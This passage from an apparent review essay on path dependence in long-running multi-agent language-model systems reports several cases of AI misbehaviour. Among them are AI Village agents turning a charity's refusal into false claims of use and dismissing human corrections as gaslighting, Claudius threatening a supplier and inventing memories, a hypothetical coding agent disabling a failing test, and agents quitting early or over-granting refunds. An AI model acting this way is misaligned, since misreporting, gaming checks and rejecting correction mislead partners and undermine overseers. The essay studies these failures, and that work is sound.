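An older experiment found a possible threshold in a more complicated game. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave each of 12 agents some resources and paired them at random. One agent in each pair could donate to the other, who received twice the amount. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

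Vallinder and Hughes ran the game five times with each of three models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew in three runs and failed in two. First-generation agents donated an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources in the successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the failed ones. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society can't build cooperation if its initial generosity is below some level.

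Five runs are too few to establish this. Even if first-generation donations had no effect on the result, the two failed runs would have the two lowest first-generation averages one time in ten. The first generation had also already played 12 rounds, so its average partly reflects how agents had responded to one another. A stronger test would start many societies at donation levels set by the experimenters, some above 50% and some below.

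### When agents exchange reasons and results

In *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026), agents saw how many of their peers had chosen each answer to a multiple-choice question, but saw no arguments. Groups that started mostly right reached the correct consensus at least 71% of the time, while groups that started mostly wrong did so at most 36% of the time. The dividing line was near 36–39% of agents initially correct, and increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents didn't help. Groups start mostly wrong on hard questions, so the difficulty of the question may determine where they end up more than chance does.

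Giving reasons helps to some extent. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studied about 10,000 groups, typically of 32 agents, that exchanged short messages, each with one supporting reason. After eight rounds, most groups with a clear initial majority still had it, but for two of the four main models, 11–12% of groups had weakened or overturned theirs. On maths problems, groups switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. The researchers repeated each set-up four times, and the repeats often followed different patterns. For example, a group might keep its majority in one repeat and lose it in another, so exchanging reasons did not remove the influence of chance.

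When agents share test results, more contact can prevent errors from accumulating. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, gave 40 agents the job of finding a hidden combination, such as the settings that cause a software fault. Each round, every surviving candidate branched into two. If a result from one contact eliminates a given wrong candidate with probability q, and an agent has d contacts, the number of wrong candidates grows each round by a factor of about

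r = 2(1 − q)^d

With q = 0.1, wrong candidates multiply at six contacts (r = 1.06) and die out at seven (r = 0.96). A search with no wrong candidates left is in what physicists call an absorbing state, which a system can enter but not leave.

Simple rule-based agents followed the theory closely, while language models often needed more contacts. On the software task, the theory predicted 10.9 contacts, but Qwen3.5-9B agents needed 12.9 when the system shared every result automatically and 29.2 when they decided what to report. The agents that chose what to report often left out negative results, which are the ones that eliminate errors. Greater reasoning effort also led GPT-6 Luna agents to concentrate on the same promising paths, reducing the number of distinct components they tested from 25.5 to 11.3. Operators should therefore share evidence automatically, because a list of everyone's current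 favourites can spread an error that a list of failed tests would remove.

### From the laboratory to deployed agents

De Marzo and colleagues' agents had two options, no memory of their own and a full view of the group. The limit to two options probably matters least, since herding also occurred when the options were ten letters or 48 songs. With memory, an agent that has notes on why it chose South might resist a majority for North, but it might also keep following an old majority after the others have switched.

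In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed agents on a grid where each saw only its four neighbours and answered yes or no. In all three small models tested, the model's own preference for one answer influenced agents far more than their neighbours did. If the bias is that strong, a group may converge on the preferred answer whichever answer most agents start with, so agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

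It is also unclear whether better models will conform less. De Marzo and colleagues found stronger majority-following in larger models and expect the problem to grow. Hashemi and colleagues found less herding in models with higher capability scores, and less in reasoning models. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. De Marzo's agents answered with little or no reasoning and had no evidence except other agents' opinions, whereas Hashemi's could read the lyrics. Deployed agents usually have some evidence of their own, such as whether a delivery arrived, which should weaken conformity if they check it.

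Groups also show signs of lock-in on more practical tasks. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies 571 records of multi-agent runs as cases where the group followed an early answer, estimate or dominant advocate and failed to change course in later rounds. But the paper classified these runs after they had failed, and successful groups may have followed an early answer just as closely.

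### Irreversible changes to a shared environment

An early choice can also become locked in when agents aren't influenced by each other's preferences. Suppose a shop can buy from two suppliers, North and South, and each of its agents would choose North 60% of the time. The first agent to order signs an exclusive contract for a year. In 40% of replicate runs, the shop will buy from South all year, even though most of the later agents would have chosen North. The first choice determines the outcome here, whereas in Pólya's urn it only changes the odds.

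Many changes can be reversed with some work, and how long they last depends on the time remaining. If one agent stores the shop's records in a clumsy format, converting them might take ten hours and save one hour a week. Every later agent has good reason to keep the clumsy format if only six weeks are left. With twenty weeks left, an agent that compares the hours spent with the hours saved should convert the records, but one that considers only today's work will not.

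Shared files can combine this effect with imitation. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a prohibited strategy can persist after the decision that introduced it, because messages and shared files spread it to other agents. An agent that would rarely invent a harmful shortcut may still follow one presented as an established plan. For example, if one coding agent disables a failing test to finish on time, others may build on the untested code until restoring the test would break everything they have added.

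The deaths in Emergence World's mixed town were also irreversible, even if the surviving agents changed their minds. An operator could test why a group sticks with a choice by forking the run and hiding the other agents' choices from each agent in half of the copies. If the agents in those copies return to the model's own preference, conformity was maintaining the choice. If they don't, the cause may be in the shared environment or in the agents' own notes. Hiding votes is easy and can break a false majority, but it won't cancel a contract, so an irreversible action needs a check before the first agent takes it.

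## When repeated runs end in the same place

Chance can decide which song a group of agents recommends or which letter it adopts, but other outcomes barely change from run to run. The fullest evidence comes from the ten replicate worlds that Alisch and colleagues ran, which developed in much the same way even though almost every message was different.

### Ten copies of one society

The fifty agents in each world ran on the model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Each agent had a fixed persona describing an invented person, and a memory that started empty and was written only by that agent. The agents had no task, but they could use a public feed, private messages and group chat rooms. An agent woke when a notification arrived or after 30 minutes without activity, and could then post, reply, read, write to its memory or do nothing. The researchers fixed no random seeds, so the worlds differed only in the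 random choice of tokens and the resulting timing.

The ten worlds ran for about 700 hours in total, roughly three days each. At eleven points in the first 65 hours, the software saved a copy of every agent, and the researchers gave the copies behavioural and personality tests. Testing the running agents instead would have made the questions part of the history being studied.

Of 37 measures of the worlds, such as how densely the agents were connected and how often talking pairs fell silent, 32 met the researchers' standard for stability. The standard is loose, because a measure passes if its standard deviation across the ten worlds is less than 0.71 times its average. But among the 31 measures the researchers plotted, the median standard deviation was 17% of the average, and the largest was 46%. The five measures that failed the standard tracked whether agents preferred similar partners,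 and all five averaged close to zero. Even a small variation is large relative to an average near zero, so these failures don't show that the worlds differed much.

Alisch and colleagues tracked how contact narrowed to a few lasting pairs. They counted two agents as in contact during any hour when they interacted, which included reading each other's posts. A pair that had recently come into contact had a 57% chance of losing it in the next hour, and a pair out of contact had only a 1.4% chance of resuming it. But the longer two agents stayed in contact, the more likely they were to continue. After seven hours in a row, the chance of an eighth was close to 90%, and the researchers used seven hours as their threshold for a lasting pair. About 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each world passed it.

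This pattern looks like the reinforcement in Pólya's urn, with each hour of contact making the next more likely. Sorting could also produce it, because badly matched pairs drop out first and well-matched ones remain. If sorting were the whole explanation, the same pairs should last in every run.

### Mostly different pairs

Some pairs formed repeatedly, but most did not. To estimate how much repetition to expect by chance, the researchers shuffled the partners within each world. They kept each agent's number of lasting partners the same, because two very sociable agents will often pair up even at random.

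| Worlds in which a pair lasted | Pairs observed | Pairs expected after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 544 | 549 |
| At least 2 | 174 | 189 |
| At least 3 | 56 | 53 |
| At least 4 | 23 | 12 |
| At least 5 | 6 | 2 |

Twenty-three pairs lasted in four or more worlds, nearly twice as many as expected from shuffling. Chance would produce that many less than once in 400 tries, so something about those agents drew them together. But 370 of the 544 pairs (68%) lasted in only one world. The counts also imply that any two worlds shared, on average, about 8.8 of their 81 lasting pairs, compared with 7.6 after shuffling. Knowing every lasting pair in one world would therefore have identified only about one in nine of those in another.

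Two agents' messages in their first two hours of contact partly predicted whether they would become a lasting pair. The researchers ran these messages through two other language models and measured patterns of internal activity that track emotions, such as anger, and character traits. When both agents' emotions were unusually strong and leaned the same way, they became a lasting pair at 1.24 times the usual rate of 4.2% per hour. For traits, the figure was 1.30. Among mismatched groups, the lowest rates were 0.69 times the usual rate for emotions and 0.59 times for traits. Similarity between the agents' fixed personalities barely predicted which pairs would last.

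Accounting for how each agent usually sounded hardly changed the result, so the signal came from how the two happened to sound at that meeting. Path dependence between two agents might look like this, with a chance difference in tone on the first day affecting who still talks to whom on the third. But how much they talked was a better predictor. Given one pair that lasted and one that didn't, expression at first contact identified the lasting pair 65% of the time. Message volume in the same period, combined with the agents' earlier activity, did so 75% of the time, and adding expression barely improved on that. Neither signal establishes a cause. To test for one, the researchers would need to fork a world at a first meeting and change what one agent wrote.

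### What failed to carry over

Few of the detailed findings held for other models and personas. The researchers ran ten more worlds with the same personas but a different model, Llama 4 Scout. Only 11 pairs lasted in three or more of those worlds, compared with the 21 expected from shuffling, and none lasted in four. The first-contact signal also disappeared, with rates 1.04 and 1.01 times the usual rate. The first Scout world had shown a strong emotional signal of 1.39, but the next nine did not reproduce it, so stopping after one world would have led to a false finding.

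Three other collections of personas, with five worlds each, showed no extra repetition of particular pairs. Five worlds are too few to rule it out, since random sets of five from the original ten usually didn't show it either. The emotional first-contact signal appeared in two of the three collections.

Even the narrowing to a few partners depended on the model. Agents running on Qwen kept an average of 3.2 lasting partners out of a possible 49, while those in the single world run on Gemini 3.8 Flash kept 39 and those in the single world run on GLM-4.5-Air kept 23. The stable outcome is therefore specific to the combination of model, personas and scaffold. The same seems to be true in Emergence World, where repeats of each town reportedly kept the same overall character. Alisch and colleagues expect agents with a shared task to stay in touch with more partners. Three days is also too short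 to show whether the worlds would have diverged later.

### Transplanting a history

The same study shows that an agent's history strongly affects what it does. In a separate world, the researchers added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They then took saved copies of twenty ordinary agents and replaced their memories with those of the authoritarian agent. They also gave the authoritarian agent each ordinary agent's memories.

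They scored every copy on 105 measures and placed it on a scale from 0, the centre of the ordinary population, to 1, the authoritarian agent's most extreme result. Ordinary agents averaged 0.19 and the authoritarian agent 0.90. Ordinary personas with authoritarian memories scored 0.60, and the authoritarian persona with ordinary memories scored 0.57. These scores are the source of the shift of about 60% toward the donor mentioned earlier. Memory had the slightly larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs, but all 20 shared one unusual donor, so a different donor might reverse that small advantage.

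Transplants also changed behaviour inside a running world. The researchers swapped the memories and conversation histories of two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, in a saved world and then restarted it. Over the next 24 hours, Jacquelynn, now carrying Leonard's history, sent 1,148 directed messages, compared with 53 in an unaltered copy of the world. More than a third of the 1,148 went to Leonard's former lasting partners. In the unaltered copy, Leonard's partner Mary addressed Leonard 574 times. After the swap, Mary never addressed Leonard but addressed Jacquelynn 30 times, so the friendship partly followed the history rather than the persona.

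These transplants show that memory affects behaviour, but they don't measure the effect of chance, because the two memories in each exchange came from agents with different personas. An authoritarian agent will tend to write authoritarian notes in every world. A closer test of path dependence would give Leonard the memory that Leonard wrote in another of the ten worlds. If Leonard then behaved more like its counterpart in that world, the shift could only have come from chance events, since both started out identical.

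### Why groups can repeat when individuals don't

Group statistics can be stable even when each member is strongly path dependent. Suppose fifty of Pólya's urns run side by side. Each urn is equally likely to end with any share of red, but the average share across the fifty has a standard deviation of only √(1/12) / √50, or about 4 percentage points. If we repeated the experiment many times, the average would fall between 42% and 58% about 95% of the time, even though each urn's early draws affected its later ones.

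In the ten worlds, the number of lasting pairs behaves somewhat like an average over many urns, while Leonard's closest partner is like the colour of one urn. The averaging works only if the urns are fairly independent. When every agent sees the same song chart or list of opinions, the group acts more like a single urn and can end up in different places in different runs.

Whether the group's total or the individual agent matters more depends on who is asking. A company with fifty sales agents may find that total sales hardly vary between replicate runs, and plan on that basis, but the experience of a customer who deals with one of those agents depends on that agent's history.

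### Conversations that settle down

Language models left to talk among themselves also tend to settle into a narrow range of meanings. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran three conversations with each of five models. In each conversation, three copies of the model talked for 1,000 rounds without a set topic. The researchers converted each block of ten rounds into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning soon stopped moving away from where it began. The average distance between the last 500 rounds and the first ten was 0.19, where 0 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length with conversations between models, ranged more widely.

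Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, including different prompts, mixed groups of models and random disturbances every 30 rounds. None reliably produced a wider range of coherent ideas. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied one model's vocabulary by 36 but reduced its movement in meaning from 0.15 to 0.02. A single model reading its own output levelled off similarly, so agreement between agents need not be the cause.

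"Collapse" is a strong word for these results. A more direct measure of how varied the ideas were within a stretch of conversation fell by only 0.02, on a scale with a maximum of 1. A run can also stay near its starting point without ending near other runs. With Phi-4 at temperature zero, replicate runs were on average 0.45 apart, three times the distance each had moved from its own start. Those runs seem to have settled in separate regions, which is closer to path dependence than to convergence. Different models also ended in partly different regions.

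Pairs of models show more recognisable endings. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post from the MATS 9.0 research programme, two copies of a model talked for 30 turns from each of five open-ended prompts. GPT-5.2 kept drifting into designing frameworks and procedures. Even after the experimenter banned frameworks, code and numbered versions, a conversation that began with why busy days feel alike had produced a branching decision procedure by turn 22. Three runs with the same ban and an instruction to talk about climbing stayed on climbing. OLMo, an open model, had no single characteristic ending across its five conversations, though each also started from a different prompt.

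Larger samples show that even a characteristic ending is far from certain. Anthropic ran 200 such conversations for each of several Claude models, according to the summary *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*. About 66% of Sonnet 4.6's conversations dwindled to single emojis, and 55% of Claude Mythos Preview's ended in circular discussion of their own inability to stop. The openings varied in wording, so the summary can't show whether the exceptions were due to chance or to the wording.

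An earlier ending, which Anthropic named the "spiritual bliss" attractor, occurred in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and vanished in later models. Alexander (2025), in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, attributes it to a slight built-in bias that repetition amplifies. On this account, repetition makes runs more alike because it amplifies a bias that every copy shares rather than an accident in one run. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman called this ending the default outcome but said that prompts could steer the models elsewhere.

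A partner can also change where a model ends up. When Ko and Geiping paired different models in debates, each usually finished somewhere between its own typical ending and its partner's. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 27% of the way toward its partners' typical endings, and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. An operator who replaces one model in a group may therefore change how the others behave.

### Does drift level off?

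Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift in long conversations settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage in a formal style while new instructions pushed it toward chattiness. In another, models played customers with fixed goals in simulated shops and airlines. At each turn, the researchers measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token differed from those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a standard of staying on task. This divergence, D, fluctuated but didn't keep rising. They then fitted the equation

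Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

If b is negative, high values of D tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, and the average change is zero at D = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the average change is zero at D = 20.4.

The equation is weaker evidence than it appears. It implies that any deviation from the stable level is multiplied by 1 + b at each turn. If b is −1, nothing carries over, and a quantity that varies randomly around a fixed average will produce exactly that value. Three of the six estimates are within 0.05 of −1, so they don't require any force that pulls the model back. Another estimate, for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders of its goal, is −2.44. Taken literally, this means each deviation would switch to the other side of the supposed stable level and grow by 44% every turn. Each fit uses only a few turns, which probably explains this result.

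The simpler finding, that divergence did not build up over eight to ten turns, is better supported. Reminders also reduced average divergence by 6 to 12% in the customer simulations, although in the rewriting task they raised its estimated level for one of the three models. But the models are old, and ten turns are a tiny part of a run that lasts weeks. A steady average could also hide path dependence if some conversations settled at a high level and others at a low one because of how they began.

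### What decides whether a difference grows

Suppose two replicate runs differ on some measure, and each day multiplies the gap by λ. If λ is 0.9, about 11% of the gap remains after three weeks. If λ is 1.05, the gap grows to 2.8 times its original size in that time. Reinforcement raises λ, for instance when an agent rereads its own notes or returns to the partner it talked to the day before. Real gaps won't grow or shrink this evenly, but a slight change in the strength of reinforcement can determine whether an early difference still matters after a month.

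The strength of the model's own bias also matters, as it did in the opinion groups. Operators can't assume a bias they measured in one set-up will hold in another, given how much the worlds changed when Alisch and colleagues replaced the model.

Outside correction lowers λ if it responds to the deviation, as a reminder of the goal or a customer's complaint about a wrong order does. New information alone may not, since random disturbances failed to broaden the conversations in the experiments by Kong and colleagues. Part of the variety between runs also depends on the roles that the designer assigns to agents. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents wrote research proposals in 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics. Groups of equals with junior personas produced the equivalent of 8.1 distinct ideas on the paper's diversity score,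 compared with 4.7 for groups of experts from different fields.

The same runs can converge by one measure and diverge by another. Chen and colleagues found that ideas spread out during a single session, even in a system whose separate sessions produced similar proposals. In the debates that Ko and Geiping studied, Grok 4.1's text became more like its opponent's while their positions stayed far apart, so someone who measured only wording would have reported agreement.

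Runs can also converge on bad behaviour. In tests that gave Claude models specific tasks, some of them harmful, about 13% of interactions reached the bliss state within 50 turns, according to an Anthropic report quoted by Nautilus. If a hundred shops use the same agent and every run develops the same fault, no shop has a copy without the fault to compare with its own. Such a fault is easier to find in advance, because a single test run will reveal it if it lasts long enough. Testers would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears at random in one run out of ten.

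## Shops, teams and assistants run by agents for weeks

Most of the longest published runs put an agent in charge of a business. An early event can affect later weeks through the business's money, stock and customers' expectations, as well as through the agent's notes. Researchers can restart a simulated business from the same first day as often as they like, but they can't do this with a real shop.

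### Simulated shops with identical starts

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, built a simulated vending machine business. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave each agent $500 and charged it a daily fee of $2. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and tell a second agent to fill the machine. It saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes in three kinds of storage. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and a run ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The main score was net worth, which is cash plus the value of unsold stock.

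| Model | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

One person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on average, but only three of its five runs ended with more than the $500 they started with. At least one run sold nothing, and the other four averaged 1,950 items or more.

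The ending of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, can be traced in the log to an early mistake. The agent assumed its orders had arrived when they were still on the way, so it couldn't stock the machine. It had also misread the rules and expected to fail after ten days without sales. It wrote to executives who didn't exist, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when its account kept being charged the $2 fee. The goods were only a few days away, so the business could probably have recovered if the agent had waited.

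This is a good candidate for path dependence, because the model, the instructions and the starting money were the same in all five runs. But other runs may have contained the same mistake about deliveries and recovered, in which case something later decided the outcome. To attribute the outcome to the delivery error, we would need to know how often the error occurred and how the runs that contained it ended.

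Runs can also differ widely when the early days have no special importance. If an agent has a 1% chance each day of breaking down for good, whatever has happened before, it will last 100 days on average, but the shortest of five runs will average 20 days and the longest about 228. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 102 days on average, so one run of 18 days is about what a constant risk would produce. An early breakdown would still ruin the final score, since these agents rarely recovered. But if the risk were constant, the first week of the surviving runs would not help predict how long they would last.

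Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when an agent broke down and when its history outgrew its context window, which is evidence against forgetting as the main cause. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day in its scratchpad but never read one, so early events can't have affected later weeks through those notes.

All the models used their tools less over time, with a marked fall after about 120 days. Some of the decline came from runs ending, but o3-mini also spent long stretches only waiting for the next day. Since every model slowed down, this looks more like drift than the result of a particular accident.

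### Newer simulations

The current version lasts a simulated year and adds adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the final balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported on a competitive version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on the same street. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182. Competition probably lowers profits, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the $63,000 estimate.

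An average also hides the differences between runs that made the first version informative. If $11,182 is the average of five runs, all five could have ended near that figure, or four could have ended near $3,000 and one near $44,000. Similar results would suggest that early accidents hardly matter, while such a wide spread would give researchers a reason to look for them.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a larger business with 20 vending machines and 1,372 products over 180 days. Four of the five models tested, all from 2026, earned less than a simple rule-based system for managing stock. The agents kept a notebook that survived when the software condensed their context, but they had trouble turning feedback into better policies.

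The simulator's design shows how a lucky first week could have lasting effects. Random shocks change each machine's demand from day to day. Under Shi and colleagues' formula, the shock raises or cuts demand by about half or more on roughly one day in three. Each shock directly affects demand for at most five more days. After that, a difference between two runs can persist only through the agent's records, decisions, stock or cash.

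If an agent drops a product after two slow days, it gets no evidence that customers would have bought the product later, because the simulator doesn't report unmet demand. The shop agent that stopped ordering from South had the same problem. Researchers could measure the effect by giving copies of an agent different shocks in the first week and identical ones afterwards.

### Tungsten cubes and a false memory in Project Vend

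In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. An agent nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and kept its own notes. People from Andon Labs did the physical work.

The clearest early event was an employee's light-hearted request for a tungsten cube, which, according to Anthropic, started a trend of orders for what Claudius later called "specialty metal items". Claudius quoted prices without checking costs. It bought many cubes and priced them below what it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's net value.

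The tungsten cube trend continued after Anthropic moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's December account of the second phase, still lists the cubes among the products. By then a separate merchandise agent was making a profit on some of them, helped by a laser etching machine that Andon Labs had bought. Something other than the model must have kept the trend going. Claudius's notes and stock may have helped, and customers who enjoyed the joke did too. Deleting the notes might have changed little, because staff could have asked for more cubes.

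It is less certain that the first request changed how the shop fared. Anthropic's staff immediately tried to get Claudius to misbehave, and they would probably have found another novelty if nobody had jokingly asked for tungsten. The shop may have lost money anyway, on a different product.

Other early events had little lasting effect. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when almost all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, discounting behaved like an attractor, a pattern the agent returned to after the conversation briefly moved it away.

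The same tendency returned in another form after Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop lost all the revenue from a sale in both cases. The chief executive denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius, which may be why it had the same weakness.

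The false memory began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it told customers it would deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

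A second false memory ended the episode. Claudius's notes recorded a meeting with security that never took place, in which it was told that someone had modified it to think it was human as an April Fool's joke. After explaining this to staff, it went back to normal work. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the confusion or how Claudius recovered, though the confusion might have lasted longer at another time of year. The episode shows that a dramatic error can disappear within two days without anyone correcting the record that contains it.

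### What the second phase changed

The shop's finances improved in the second phase, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. But Anthropic had changed a great deal at once, moving Claudius to new models and giving it a customer database, a web browser, reminders and a display of what it had paid for each item. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting. Customers also grew tired of pressing for deals, and the business expanded to New York and London.

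Because so much changed at once, we can't tell how much of the result came from the model and how much from everything else. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, call separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's one of the field's main unresolved measurement problems. The changes in Project Vend also hide any effect of the shop's early history. A shop with a disastrous first month might have reached the same result as one that began well once both had the new tools.

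Claudius and the chief executive also sometimes chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence", much like the bliss conversations between copies of Claude. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a similar escalation among agents running seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and their neighbours in the industry, with more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales. Many of the models began using grandiose language, which seemed to grow over time as agents read their own and one another's messages. One chief executive agent filled its reasoning with talk of nuclear apocalypse while it waited about half an hour for a human to process refunds.

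Most runs of those models would probably drift this way, though a delay or an excited message may determine when the drift starts. It was also reversible, since Anthropic largely stopped the overnight conversations with firmer prompts.

In the same report, a customer asked one agent to attach trust and business scores to every message, and the agent kept doing so in later conversations with other customers. During a "Happy Hour" it offered everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs observed that the agent seemed far more concerned with the scores than with profit.

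The scores may have made these losses worse, but they can't fully explain them, since Andon Labs found that all its agents went too far to please customers. The effects on the business were also brief. After a customer warned the agent about its finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the Happy Hour orders.

### Later shops

Andon Labs then gave agents whole premises to run. In San Francisco, it signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to open a shop, Andon Market. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes an early decision that had almost no effect for months. Luna, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. When one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no action under the contract. Andon Labs eventually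 told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

The policy was in storage all along, but it couldn't influence Luna's decision until Luna retrieved it. The prompt that restored the policy also asked whether Luna should keep the worker, so the result partly reflects human intervention. To separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the question, Andon Labs could have asked one copy of Luna to reassess the worker without mentioning the rules.

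The shop was still losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm in mid-April has had similar trouble. An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages the café, and human baristas make the coffee. Mona's early mistakes, which Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs describing in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, included ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

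*Meet Mona* (Daily Sabah, 2026) reported that by May the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

The wasteful first weeks may not explain the café's poor results seven months later. The useless stock left less money for other things, but the café may also have attracted curious visitors at first and lost them as the novelty wore off, and Stockholm has plenty of other cafés. A second café with the same model and budget, but without the early ordering mistakes, might have been just as empty by November.

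*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes replicate runs by Andon Labs in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89, but none of its five businesses made a sale. It also spent little on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service, which suggests that the consistent lack of sales came from the model's cautious habits rather than five separate accidents. Three days is too short to show whether early choices would have mattered later.

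### The AI Village

The AI Village is a group of agents that the research project AI Digest has run for more than a year. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how it grew from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight. The agents run on models from several developers. Each has its own computer, and they talk in a group chat. They get a new goal every one to three weeks, such as opening merchandise stores or reducing global poverty.

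After 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it condenses the file when the file gets too long. The agent tends to keep its conclusions but not its doubts, as with the shop agent's note about South.

During the poverty project, the agents built a website where people could check which benefits they could claim, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automatic refusal. The agents treated the reply as evidence that their tool was useful, and saved this to memory as a point to include in all future outreach. By the end of the campaign, they were telling prospective partners that Heifer was using the tool to check more than 100 million people and had cut its screening time by 90%.

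Here the path from an early event to later behaviour is unusually clear. Heifer refused, but the agents recorded its reply in memory as proof that the tool was useful, then exaggerated that proof in later messages. But the agents wanted proof that would persuade outsiders, so if Heifer hadn't answered, they might have exaggerated a different email. Running copies of the agents from just before the reply, with the reply removed from half of them, would show whether it changed the amount of false advertising or only which charity the advertising named.

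Human correction didn't always end these chains. The agents once spent a day looking for a document that had never existed. When people told them this, they took the correction as gaslighting and pointed to logs that showed only that they had searched. A later history of the Village described the incident as a "formative moment" in which agents trusted their collective experience over official statements. Any agent that reads this history now gets a lesson in doubting human corrections, even though the humans were right in this case.

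Something similar happened in a game where some agents were secret saboteurs. The others voted out an agent called Claude Code after a technical fault, and an administrator explained the next day that the fault was real. They let the vote stand. One agent recorded in memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

Most of the Village's records had much less influence. The agents wrote onboarding guides but didn't direct newcomers to them, and they wrote down lessons that they later had to relearn. They now have a tool for searching the Village's history but still don't use it routinely. Kozobarich compares this with TerraLingua, a simulated world in which written artefacts stabilised knowledge only when later agents read and reused them. An agent reads its own memory file at the start of every session, so a false claim there can matter more than a careful guide in a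 shared folder.

Some habits recurred without any visible link between the occasions. In one project, the agents took five minutes to turn a scavenger hunt into a worldwide scheme with dashboards and backup procedures. In a later fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, they put more effort into proving that donations were safe than into finding donors. A shared tendency towards procedure explains both cases more simply than a memory of the scavenger hunt does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead had a habit of stopping early. It kept promising progress and then quitting, once with 80 minutes left, until repeated reminders got it working again.

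Each change of goal partly resets the Village, because a claim about a benefits checker has little use in the next project. But the agents keep their memories, new agents arrive, and the organisers change the tools. Observers can trace how a false claim spreads through the Village, but they have no second run without the claim to compare it with.

### Persistent state in Agents of Chaos

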